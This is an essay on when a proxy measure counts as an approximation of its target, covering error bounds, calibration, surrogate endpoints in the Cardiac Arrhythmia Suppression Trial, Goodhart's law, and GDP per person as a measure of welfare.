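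A 95 percent error bound can mean two different things. If a survey method has a 95 percent chance of being within 3 points in *every* country, each country's figure deserves some trust. If the method is within 3 points in 95 percent *of countries*, the other 5 percent may be the same oil exporters every year, and someone who asks about one of them would get a bad figure however often the survey was repeated.

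When many cases are compared, a margin that probably holds for each one may still fail for some. Suppose that 20 countries each have an independent 95 percent chance of being within the margin. The chance that all 20 are within it is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. The 2*e* rules require all 20 to be within the margin, so they usually would not apply.

A simple fix is to widen the margins. If each of the 20 figures has at most a 0.25 percent chance of falling outside its margin, the chance that any of them does is at most 20 times that, or 5 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. When errors are normally distributed, a 3-point margin has to grow only to about 4.6 points for 20 countries and about 6.2 points for 1,000. The ranking and choosing rules then hold with at least 95 percent probability. A probabilistic bound of this kind seems good enough to call one quantity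 an approximation of another.

The weak point is the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. The wider margins depend on how common very large errors are, and we can learn little from a few hundred checks about errors that occur once in 20,000 cases. A bell curve fitted to ordinary errors would not account for a stuck sensor.

### Approximation algorithms and heuristics

Computer scientists reserve the name "approximation algorithm" for methods with a proven guarantee. Williamson and Shmoys (2011) describe the trade-off that makes such methods necessary in *An Introduction to Approximation Algorithms*. For many problems, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no method can quickly find the best solution for every input. An approximation algorithm runs quickly on every input but may not find the best solution.

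Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani's *Coping with NP-completeness* defines the guarantee as a limit on the maximum error. When the aim is to minimize a quantity, a method's *approximation ratio* is the maximum, over all inputs, of the value the method achieves divided by the smallest possible value.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, where going direct is never longer than a detour. Christofides found a method whose trip is never more than one and a half times as long as the shortest, and it took decades for anyone to prove a lower ratio. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (2026) recounts that the eventual improvement was a randomised algorithm with a ratio strictly smaller than 3/2. The algorithm's guarantee limits the average length of the trip over its own random choices, and it holds for every set of cities.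 Computer scientists therefore accept a randomised method as long as its guarantee covers every input.

The convention for approximation algorithms is looser than the bounded-error requirement in one respect, because the guaranteed bound doesn't have to be small. Dasgupta and his co-authors describe a method for covering *n* items with as few sets as possible. It never uses more than ln *n* times the minimum number of sets. For a million items, that allows almost 14 times as many sets as necessary, yet the method still counts as an approximation algorithm.

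A heuristic can also have an error bound for one particular case. Any round trip must connect all the cities, so it is at least as long as the shortest network of roads that connects them, which a computer can find quickly. If a delivery firm's rule of thumb gives a trip of 105 kilometres and the shortest network is 100 kilometres long, the trip is at most 5 percent longer than the shortest possible trip. This should count as an approximation in the strict sense, but only for this case, because the rule of thumb has no general guarantee.

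### Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization

Norton uses the word "approximation" less strictly. He counts inexact descriptions as approximations and sets no general limit on the inexactness. He is more interested in how approximations differ from *idealizations*. An idealization, in his usage, is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

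Take a body of unit mass falling through air. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures the air's resistance, its speed after *t* seconds is

*v*(*t*) = (*g*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)) = *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + …

Early in a fall with drag, *gt* is close to the body's speed. The statement that the speed is *gt* is an approximation, while a body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly *gt*, is an idealization. With drag, *gt* is too high by at most *gkt*²/2, where *k* is the drag constant. If *k* is 0.1 per second, *gt* gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, and the true speed is about 9.3. After ten seconds, *gt* gives 98 and the true speed is about 62.

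Norton's distinction matters because a good approximation may not correspond to any idealization. As a ball of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4 (about 2.36), so 3π/4 is a good approximation for very long ellipsoids. The infinite shape that the ellipsoids approach is a cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. This is about 15 percent below 3π/4, so it remains a poor approximation however long the ellipsoid gets. A statistician who replaces a very large population with an infinite one takes the same kind of step, and needs a reason to think that the infinite case behaves like the large one.

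Norton's definition is closer to the bounded-error requirement than it seems. He assumes that each target has some standard, even if vague, for how much inexactness is acceptable, and he leaves it unstated because his argument works with any standard. So to call GDP per person an approximation in his sense, we would still need some idea of how inexact it is and how much inexactness we would accept.

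### Uncontrolled approximations

Some of the most successful calculations in physics pose a harder challenge because they have no proven error bound. Physicists call a simplification an *uncontrolled approximation* when they cannot estimate its effect on the answer. In *Theories Without Models*, Antoniou and Thébault (2023) make a similar distinction for what they call mathematical idealizations. An idealization is controlled if current science can explain why its effect is negligible, as it can for replacing the sine of a small angle with the angle itself in the theory of the pendulum. It is uncontrolled if nobody can currently explain this, and uncontrollable if there is good reason to think nobody ever will.

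The main example is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Physicists calculate its predictions as a sum of increasingly complicated terms and stop after the first few. For the electron's magnetism, they have calculated five terms, the last of which required 12,672 diagrams. Stopping early is ordinarily safe because the remaining terms add up to very little. But physicists have strong reasons to think that this sum diverges, so adding enough terms would eventually make the answer worse.

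The early terms might still be close to a definite answer, but the series alone doesn't determine which one. If *g* is the strength of the interaction, we can add e^(−1/*g*) to the answer without changing any term of the series. This addition is less than 0.00005 when *g* is 0.1, but 0.37 when *g* is 1. In quantum electrodynamics, where the interaction is weak, an addition of this form would be far too small to detect, but physicists have no proof that the true discrepancy is that small. Fraser, in *The Real Problem with Perturbative Quantum Field Theory*, draws on Norton and concludes that such calculations produce approximations without specifying any underlying model.

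The calculated magnetic moment of the electron agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion, which makes it one of the most accurate predictions in science. It would be odd not to call it an approximation just because no one has proved a bound on its error.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought a legitimate approximation should start from the full calculation and drop terms only after showing that they were small. In a passage quoted in ezyang's blog post *Ad hoc approximations*, he applies this standard to Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the sun shifts by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. Classical mechanics explains all but 43 of these, and general relativity explains the rest. But physicists had calculated the 43 for an imaginary universe with a single central mass, then added it to a classical calculation for the other planets. Nobody could do the full relativistic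 calculation, so Feyerabend called the result an "ad hoc" approximation. He was right that the justification was incomplete, but astronomers have since computed planetary orbits with the main relativistic corrections for all the planets together, and the 43 arcseconds have held up.

Terms that people neglect without checking can also be large. Early calculations from Newton's theory of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit rotates, and some astronomers began to doubt the theory. Clairaut then included the next set of terms in the calculation, and they supplied the missing half.

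Luo and Chua use this episode in their case against demanding mathematical closeness. They accept that a proof of convergence is the gold standard but argue that it is often unavailable. A model's false assumptions may be too entangled to relax one at a time, or a quantity may jump as an assumption is relaxed. When a proof does arrive, it is often long after scientists needed a reason to trust the model. In 1949, Freeman Dyson wrote that his version of quantum electrodynamics was "justified by its success in applications rather than by its theoretical derivation". Luo and Chua think he was entitled to use it.

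One of their alternatives to a proof is measurement. The gap between a model's predictions and the measured values serves as an error bound, and scientists can rely on it more if it stays small across different experiments and shrinks when they refine the model. This is a form of *calibration*, which means comparing a measure with its target in cases where both are known, as the bathroom scale's manufacturer did.

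A bound obtained this way holds only over the range that has been tested. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom gave the correct value, to three figures, of the Rydberg constant, which determines the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Physicists refined the model for years but gave it up because discrepancies persisted in new experiments.

The margin of error in calculating a model's prediction can also be mistaken for the margin between that prediction and the real value. In the 1960s, physicists used the Ising model, a simple model of magnets, to predict a number describing how a gas behaves near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. They calculated 5.20, give or take 0.15, but experiments suggested about 4.2. The 0.15 covered only the uncertainty in the calculation, and the prediction missed the measured value by more than six times that amount. The Ising model was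 still slightly closer than older theories, which gave 3.

Luo and Chua also count a looser kind of closeness, where the same feature appears in several models with different assumptions. Early models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical, and each contained a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Physicists suspected that the symmetry caused the singularities. Later theorems that didn't assume this symmetry still led to singularities, now defined as places where the paths of particles or light end. This is a good reason to think that singularities don't depend on the symmetry. But no number measures how far one definition is from the other, so nobody could use this kind of closeness to rank two black holes or choose between them.

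### Must anyone know the bound?

There is a case for dropping the condition that somebody knows the error bound. A bathroom scale that never errs by more than 2 kilograms was that accurate before anybody tested it, and quantum electrodynamics was accurate before anybody compared it with experiment. On this view, whether a measure approximates a target depends on the two quantities, not on what anyone knows about them.

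It is reasonable to call a quantity an approximation when its error has a bound that nobody knows, but such a bound can't be used for ranking or choosing. In the 1930s, Carl Ludwig Siegel and Arnold Walfisz established a limit on how unevenly the primes can be spread among the possible remainders when we divide them by a given number. Their limit contains a constant that exists, but the proof gives no way to calculate it. Mathematicians can use such a limit to prove other theorems about large enough numbers, but not to work out how large the error might be at a billion.

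According to *On Errors and Approximations*, physicists strongly discourage publishing a measurement without error limits because it is "essentially meaningless". Franklin (2026), however, argues that the pursuit of rigour has distracted philosophers of physics from the questions they set out to answer. The bounded-error requirement can be met without that kind of rigour. A bound is enough if it comes from repeated calibration or holds with high probability for all the cases under comparison. Without a proof or a calibration, the claim that one quantity approximates another may still be true, but it gives nobody else a reason to rely on the figure in a particular case.

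## What a proxy offers, and why correlation is not an error bound

People who judge weight by waist size usually rely on the association between the two, without a proof or a calibration. They know roughly why the association exists: fat around the middle adds to both. Knowing the reason makes it less likely that the association is a coincidence and helps predict exceptions. For example, someone who builds leg muscle gets heavier without gaining inches at the waist.

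Researchers often use proxies because they can't measure the quantity in their theory. Eric (2009), in *Use of proxies in science*, a blog post on the history of economics, gives the example of George Stigler and Warren Nutter, who wanted to know whether modern industry inevitably leads to monopoly. In economic theory, the relevant quantity was the long-run elasticity of demand, which is how much buyers respond to a price change once they have had time to adjust. Stigler and Nutter couldn't measure this, so they estimated how concentrated each industry was. Eric thinks it is by no means obvious that concentration was a good guide to what the theory was about.

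A reader of the post suggests measuring how many people are in a busy room by counting everyone who enters and leaves. This is less direct than counting heads, but it may be more accurate, because people come and go during a head count. If we know how many people were there at the start and we miss nobody at the door, the count is exactly right. So an indirect measure can be an approximation if we have an argument that limits its error. Stigler and Nutter had only a reason to expect concentration and monopoly power to go together.

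### Perfect correlation and large errors

The usual measure of association is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when all the cases lie exactly on one rising straight line, and it doesn't matter which line. Suppose that in every case

measure = 3 × target + 100.

If a measure always equals 3 times the target plus 100, its correlation with the target is perfect. But when the target is 10, the measure is 130, and when the target is 200, the measure is 700. The error is twice the target plus 100, so it has no upper limit if the target has none. Replacing 3 and 100 with 3,000 and 100,000 would make the errors far larger, and *r* would still be 1.

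This measure is still useful for ranking because it puts every pair of cases in the right order. To get the target's value, we have to subtract 100 and divide by 3, but we can't learn those two numbers from the measure alone. We can calculate them from two cases in which we know the target. If targets of 10 and 50 give measures of 130 and 250, the measure rises by 120 when the target rises by 40, so the slope is 3 and the constant is 100.

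Calculating *r* also requires cases in which we know both quantities. Anyone who reports a correlation between GDP per person and living standards must already have chosen some number to represent living standards.

Medical researchers often need to know whether a new instrument agrees with an old one well enough to replace it. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman warn that many researchers judge this by a correlation coefficient, which is misleading. If a new thermometer always reads 5 degrees higher than the old one, their readings are perfectly correlated, but a nurse who switched to the new one would find fevers in healthy patients.

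### The spread that a correlation leaves

Suppose we do know the best line for converting the measure into a prediction of the target. We can then work out how far off the predictions typically are. Let *s* be the target's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average, and let *q* be the standard deviation of the measure. To keep the algebra short, record both quantities as distances from their averages. If we predict the target *t* as *c* times the measure *m*, the average squared miss is

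average of (*t* − *cm*)² = *s*² − 2*crsq* + *c*²*q*² = (*cq* − *rs*)² + *s*²(1 − *r*²).

The first step uses the definition of *r*, which makes the average of *t* times *m* equal to *rsq*. In the final expression, the first term is a square, so the best we can do is make it zero by choosing *c* = *rs*/*q*. That leaves *s*²(1 − *r*²), and its square root is the typical size of the remaining miss:

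*s*√(1 − *r*²).

This shrinks slowly as the correlation rises.

| Correlation *r* | Share of the target's spread that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.98 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 4% |

Jones and Klenow report a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per person and their measure of welfare. Countries differ in income by large factors, so economists usually work with logarithms. If the natural logarithm of the welfare measure has a standard deviation of 1.5, a factor of about 4.5, then the errors in predicting it from GDP have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.98²), or about 0.30. An error of 0.30 in the logarithm means that the true value is about 35 percent above the prediction or about 26 percent below it.

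If the errors follow a bell curve, the prediction is off by more than that for about a third of countries. For about one in 20, it is off by more than 0.58, which means the true value is at least 80 percent above the prediction or at least 44 percent below it.

The correlation alone doesn't guarantee that the errors follow a bell curve. In a list of 150 countries, *r* could be 0.98 if the predictions were exactly right for 144 countries and wrong by a factor of about 4.4 for the other six.

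### Restricting the range

A high correlation across very different cases can be much lower among similar ones, even when the errors are just as large. If σ is the spread that remains after prediction, the formula rearranges to

*r*² = 1 − σ²/*s*².

If we select countries with similar values of the measure, their target values are also closer together, so *s* falls. But the prediction is no better for any of these countries than before, so σ remains at 0.30. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order if both quantities follow bell curves.

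| Countries compared | Spread of the log target, *s* | Remaining spread, σ | Correlation *r* | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 6% |
| A group with similar values | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 20% |
| A group with very similar values | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 33% |

Living standards are obviously higher in Norway than in Niger, so people are more likely to consult a statistic when comparing Norway with Denmark. For that comparison, the worldwide correlation gives far too much confidence. Adding extreme cases to the sample can also raise the correlation without making any existing figure more accurate.

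### Calibration step by step

Calibration can supply the missing information about errors. Suppose health workers in a town want to estimate people's weights with a tape measure, because they have no scales to carry from house to house. They could proceed as follows:

1. *Collect a validation sample.* They choose 199 adults at random from the town, bring them to a clinic, and record both waist and weight.
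2. *Fit a line.* Using 100 of these adults, they find that the best prediction of weight in kilograms is 1.1 times the waist in centimetres, minus 25.
3. *Find the errors.* They apply this formula to the other 99 adults and list the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. The 95th is 14 kilograms.
4. *Apply the result to new cases.* For a new adult with a 90-centimetre waist, the formula gives 74 kilograms, so they report a weight between 60 and 88.

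This range has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the new adult's weight if the workers choose that adult in the same way as the other 99. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the chance that it is one of the five largest is 5 percent. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it needs a lot of data when the required probability is high. To compare 20 adults safely, the workers would need a margin that fails at most once in 400 cases, which requires at least 399 adults in the third step.

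At this point, the weight calculated from the formula is an approximation with a probabilistic bound, provided the margin is small enough for the purpose. A margin of 14 kilograms may be good enough for ordering life jackets, but it is too wide for setting a dose of a powerful drug. Waist size in centimetres is still only a proxy for weight.

The guarantee covers adults whom the workers choose the same way they chose the sample. It may fail in another town, or in the same town after a famine. The margin may also fail mostly for one group, such as pregnant women.

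### When errors do not carry over

A prediction system can perform much worse in new places, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Many American hospitals have used this model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that when outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients in hospital.

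Engineers at Meta have built software to look for such problems before anyone relies on a proxy. In one case that Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, report, Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were running scams. The target was the judgement of expert reviewers, who had labelled about 42,000 accounts out of more than a million. There were three candidate proxies, one based on larger-scale human review and two on language models. (The company altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality, but kept their relative sizes.)

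The human-review proxy agreed strongly with the experts on the accounts they had labelled, but most of those accounts came from a queue of suspicious ones. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the proxy identified only 17 percent of scams, and the other two proxies identified about 30 percent each. The experts judged 31.9 percent of the labelled accounts to be scams, but the reweighted estimate for the platform was 3.0 percent.

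A standard correction, called prediction-powered inference, did not solve the problem. It adjusts the proxy's overall average by the average error in the validation sample:

corrected estimate = proxy average for everyone + (target average in the sample − proxy average in the sample).

This works well if the sample resembles the whole population. Here it only lowered the human-review proxy's estimate from 13.9 to 10.7 percent, still more than three times the reweighted figure. The reweighted figure was itself uncertain because a few accounts had very large weights. Meta rejected all three proxies.

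A researcher can test whether errors carry over by calibrating in several places, then using all but one to predict the one left out. If the predictions are poor, or the best-fitting line changes a lot from place to place, the error margin for a new place has to be wider. Darmon and colleagues consider this kind of check unreliable with fewer than five places.

*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) points out that data on a proxy alone don't constrain the distribution of the target, so we have to assume something about the errors. A modest assumption can be enough. If a register lists 60 percent of adults as employed, and we have good reason to think that it misclassifies at most 2 percent of all adults, the true share should be between 58 and 62 percent.

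### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Even a calibrated formula for estimating weight from waist size would be useless for judging the effect of a girdle, which narrows the waist without reducing weight. The same problem arises whenever people change a proxy in the hope of changing the target, and in medicine it has led to deaths.

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths. The NIH registry entry for a trial of such drugs, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reports that about 8 to 15 percent of patients who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year, and that usually half of those deaths were sudden. Most earlier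 drug trials had been too small to settle whether the drugs prevented deaths, and so was a pilot study of 500 patients.

The full trial began in 1987 at 27 centres. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US heart institute that ran the trial, doctors first gave drugs openly to see who responded. Patients went on to the main stage only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 did so, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to the active drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient in the comparison.

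In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. The final totals, after an average of 10 months, were 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats | 43 | 16 |
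| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too because of excess deaths. They did not know how encainide and flecainide had caused the extra deaths. One possibility is that the extra beats were mostly a sign of a damaged heart, so removing them did little to treat the damage, while the drugs did harm in some other way.

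The trial also established these results for only some heart conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, criticises doctors for extending them to many others.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy for an outcome such as death a *surrogate endpoint*. In the same month that the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of the term. As Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, defines it, a surrogate is valid if testing whether the treatments differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions. Let *S* be a patient's history on the surrogate so far and *x* the treatment. For death as the outcome, they are

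- death rate given *S* and *x* = death rate given *S*
- death rate given *S* ≠ death rate overall.

The second condition requires only that the surrogate helps to predict death. The first is much more demanding, because it requires patients with the same history of extra beats to die at the same rate whether they take the drug or the placebo. The drug can then affect survival only through the beats. If this had been true of encainide and flecainide, and fewer extra beats had always meant a lower risk, patients on these drugs would have died less often than those on the placebo. They died more often, so at least one of those assumptions was false.

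Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

The first condition is also hard to meet. Prentice considers a trial of breast cancer screening that counts advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer have the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of statistical methods, calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

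Even a perfect correlation isn't enough to meet it. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, studied cases in which the surrogate and the true outcome are perfectly correlated within each group of a trial. Suppose that survival in months equals the score on some blood test for patients on a placebo, and the score minus 10 for patients on a drug. If the drug raises the average score from 50 to 55, it shortens average survival from 50 months to 45.

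Prentice deliberately asked only for a valid test of whether a treatment has an effect, so a surrogate that meets his criterion doesn't necessarily show how many deaths the treatment prevents. To learn that, researchers can calibrate effects instead of levels by collecting past trials that measured both outcomes and checking whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the target. Surrogates often fail this check. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, notes that surrogates are usually acceptable for predicting how individual patients will do, but less often for predicting a treatment's effect.

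Darmon and colleagues describe a calibration of this kind. A Meta team wanted to know how changes to its systems affected customers' failure to pay, but the true figures took at least 60 days to arrive. The team had a model that predicted them immediately. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones (*r* ≈ 0.9), and the best-fit line had a slope of 0.98. But the predicted effect had the wrong sign in four comparisons, and predictions for comparisons left out of the fitting were too inaccurate to pass the team's check. The team now uses the model to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and waits for the real figures when it needs to know the exact size of the effect.

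### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to a related problem in economic policy. Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* that around 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England studied the demand for money and found a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money, people's incomes and interest rates. The relationship held for £M3, a broad measure of money that included interest-paying bank deposits.

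The Bank used this finding to argue for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending. If the relationship was stable, the Bank could control the quantity of money by changing interest rates. The limits ended in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart thinks the policy change was a large part of the reason. Banks were free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from banks and depositing what they borrowed. Those loans and deposits added to £M3 without a matching rise in spending.

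Other countries had similar trouble, and the relationship that broke down most was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen. In 1975, Goodhart joked about this in a footnote to a conference paper. In its usual wording, his law is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is a goal that people try to reach, not the quantity that a measure stands in for.)

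Pressure may not be the whole explanation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), reposted on a central banking blog, Goodhart notes that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had looked most stable. Some of that apparent stability was probably luck, so we should expect the chosen measures to do worse afterwards even if nobody acted on them. But without that luck they would be about as unreliable as the others, so luck wouldn't explain why they became the worst.

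A correlation describes the mix of cases it was measured on, so it can stop holding once people try to improve the proxy. Suppose a slimming club finds a correlation of 0.9 between its members' waist size and weight, then offers a prize for the smallest waist, and some members start wearing girdles. The 0.9 is still correct for the old measurements, taken when hardly anyone wore a girdle, but the new measurements come from a different mix of cases. A 95 percent margin from calibration can fail in the same way, because it is guaranteed only if new cases arise as the old ones did.

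A maximum bound on the error doesn't depend on the mix of cases. If the error is at most *b* for every case in the domain, it is at most *b* for any case in the domain that people seek out or create to win a prize. Even an opponent who knows exactly how an approximation algorithm works and chooses the worst possible network can't push its answer past the guaranteed ratio.

An error bound holds only within its domain. Suppose the club gives its prize for weight instead and uses the bathroom scale that is never off by more than 2 kilograms. If members stand on it unsupported, the scale's errors can help a member by at most 2 kilograms. But a member who leans on a towel rail can lower the reading by 20 kilograms. The manufacturer's bound is still true, because it covers only people who stand unsupported, so the club has to make sure that nobody holds the rail before it relies on the bound.

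## GDP per person and the standard of living

Simon Kuznets's 1934 warning about national income was narrower than the version people usually quote. In *National Income, 1929-32*, a US Department of Commerce report that the Senate had requested, he explained that a total for national income leaves out how people share the income and how hard and unpleasant it is to earn. "Therefore", he wrote, welfare can scarcely be inferred from national income "as defined above". Modern quotations often drop both phrases, but the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* keeps them. With them, the warning applies to one definition of income, and welfare might still be inferred from some better-defined total.

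Kuznets also listed inferences he thought people drew too often (reproduced in Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income*). One was that a 30 percent fall in national income means a corresponding fall in welfare. Another was that a nation with twice the income of another is twice "as well off". He thought such statements could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'". Economists have since worked out some of these conditions, and how wrong the inferences can be when they don't hold.

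### Weitzman's theorem

In 1976, the economist Martin Weitzman proved that under certain conditions, *net national product*, a figure in the national accounts, tracks welfare. It equals a country's consumption plus its net investment (investment minus the wear on existing buildings and machines). Weitzman showed that investment belongs in the total because its value reflects the consumption it will make possible later.

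Suppose a family lives off a fund of $1,000 that earns 5 percent a year. This year it spends $30 of the $50 interest and saves the other $20. If we discount future spending at 5 percent, everything the family will ever spend is worth $1,000 today, as long as it doesn't let money pile up forever. Spending $50 a year forever is also worth $1,000. So the steady level of consumption worth as much as the family's actual plan equals its income of $50, not the $30 it spends this year.

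The proof for a whole economy is short. Let *C* be consumption, *K* the stock of capital, *p* the price of a unit of capital, *r* the interest rate, and *V* the present value of all consumption from now on. As time passes, *V* grows at the rate *r* and shrinks by whatever people consume, so

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *C*.

But *V* changes only because the capital stock changes. If the price *p* equals the value of the future consumption that one more unit of capital provides, then d*V*/d*t* = *p* × d*K*/d*t*. Putting the two together gives

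*C* + *p* × d*K*/d*t* = *rV*.

The left side is net national product, and the right side is the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as the consumption path the economy will actually follow.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- *Prices reflect value.* The price of each kind of capital equals the value of the consumption it will add. Pollution and monopoly both break this link.
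- *The accounts are complete.* The capital stock includes everything that helps to produce future consumption, such as forests, fish stocks, skills and knowledge. Official accounts omit much of this.
- *There is no free progress.* Output grows only because capital grows. In reality, technology also improves in ways that nobody records as investment.
- *Welfare is discounted consumption.* Twice the consumption means twice the welfare, the discount rate is constant, and it doesn't matter who does the consuming, how long they live or how hard they work.

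All four fail to some extent, and the errors can be large. Suppose a country consumes 100 a year and has no net investment, but better technology alone raises its consumption by 1.5 percent a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the equivalent steady consumption is 100 × 5/(5 − 1.5), or about 143. Net national product is still 100, which is 30 percent too low.

The last assumption causes the most error in comparisons between countries, because people who die at 60 don't have the same standard of living as people who consume the same amount each year and die at 80. GDP is also further from welfare than net national product is, because it doesn't subtract the wear on capital and it includes profits that go to foreign owners. Weitzman's theorem provides a defined target and a common scale, and the error is zero in an ideal economy, but the theorem doesn't limit the error in a real one.

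### A life drawn at random

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, took a different route. They defined welfare so that it includes length of life, leisure and inequality, and then calculated it. They imagine a person called Rawls who is about to live his whole life as a random resident of some country. He doesn't know whether he will be rich or poor, how much he will have to work, or when he will die. What share of American consumption would make him indifferent between a life in the United States and a life in France? That share, λ, is France's *consumption-equivalent welfare*. (The name refers to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". The philosopher gave priority to the worst off, whereas Jones and Klenow give everyone equal weight.)

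In each year of his life, Rawls gets utility of

*u* = *ū* + log *C* + *v*(*ℓ*).

Here *C* is his consumption, *ℓ* is the share of his waking hours that he doesn't spend at work, and *v*(*ℓ*) is the value of that leisure. The logarithm means that doubling his consumption adds the same amount to his utility whether he starts out rich or poor. The leisure term is about −7.1 × (1 − *ℓ*)², so the utility he loses by working rises with the square of his hours. The constant *ū* sets the value of being alive. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with research on how much money people trade for small risks of death. This makes *ū* equal to 5 when average American consumption is set to 1.

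The simplest version of the calculation ignores discounting and growth, and assumes that the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve across the population. Rawls's expected lifetime utility is then his life expectancy, *e*, times the average utility of a year:

*U* = *e* × (*ū* + log *c* + *v*(*ℓ*) − σ²/2).

Here *c* is average consumption, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption. Inequality lowers the total because Rawls would lose more by falling below the average than he would gain by rising equally far above it.

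To find λ for country *i*, we multiply American consumption by λ until life in the two countries is equally good. This adds log λ to the utility of every American year, so *e*(US) × (*u*(US) + log λ) = *e*(*i*) × *u*(*i*). Solving for log λ gives a sum of four terms:

- *Life expectancy:* *u*(*i*) × (*e*(*i*) − *e*(US))/*e*(US)
- *Consumption:* log *c*(*i*) − log *c*(US)
- *Leisure:* *v*(*ℓ*(*i*)) − *v*(*ℓ*(US))
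- *Inequality:* −(σ(*i*)² − σ(US)²)/2.

In 2007, σ was 0.471 in France and 0.658 in the United States, so the inequality term was 0.106, which raised French welfare by about 11 percent. Life expectancy was 80.8 in France and 77.8 in the United States, a difference of nearly 4 percent. Since a year of life in France was worth roughly 4.4 units of utility, the extra years raised French welfare by almost a fifth.

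For 13 countries, Jones and Klenow used household surveys, mostly from the 2000s, that covered from about 10,000 people in Russia to 1.1 million in Indonesia. This let them use the actual spread of consumption and working hours at each age instead of assuming a bell curve. For 152 countries, they applied the simple formula to published averages for 2007. They had working hours for only 52 countries and used the American figure for the rest, which amounts to making no correction for hours. The two methods agree fairly well, with results that differ by 6.7 percent on average in the countries with surveys.

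### How far GDP per person is from welfare

Across the 13 countries, the correlation between log GDP per person and log welfare is 0.98. The median gap between the two measures is about 35 percent of the GDP figure. In France, GDP per person was 67 percent of the American level and consumption, including government services, was 60 percent, but welfare was 92 percent.

In each row of the table, GDP per person multiplied by the four factors equals welfare, apart from rounding. The leisure factor includes inequality in working hours.

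| Country | GDP per person (US = 100) | Length of life | Share of GDP consumed | Leisure | Equality of consumption | Welfare (US = 100) | GDP ÷ welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 75.2 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 96.6 | 0.78 |
| France | 67.2 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 91.8 | 0.73 |
| Russia | 37.0 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 20.7 | 1.8 |
| South Africa | 16.0 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
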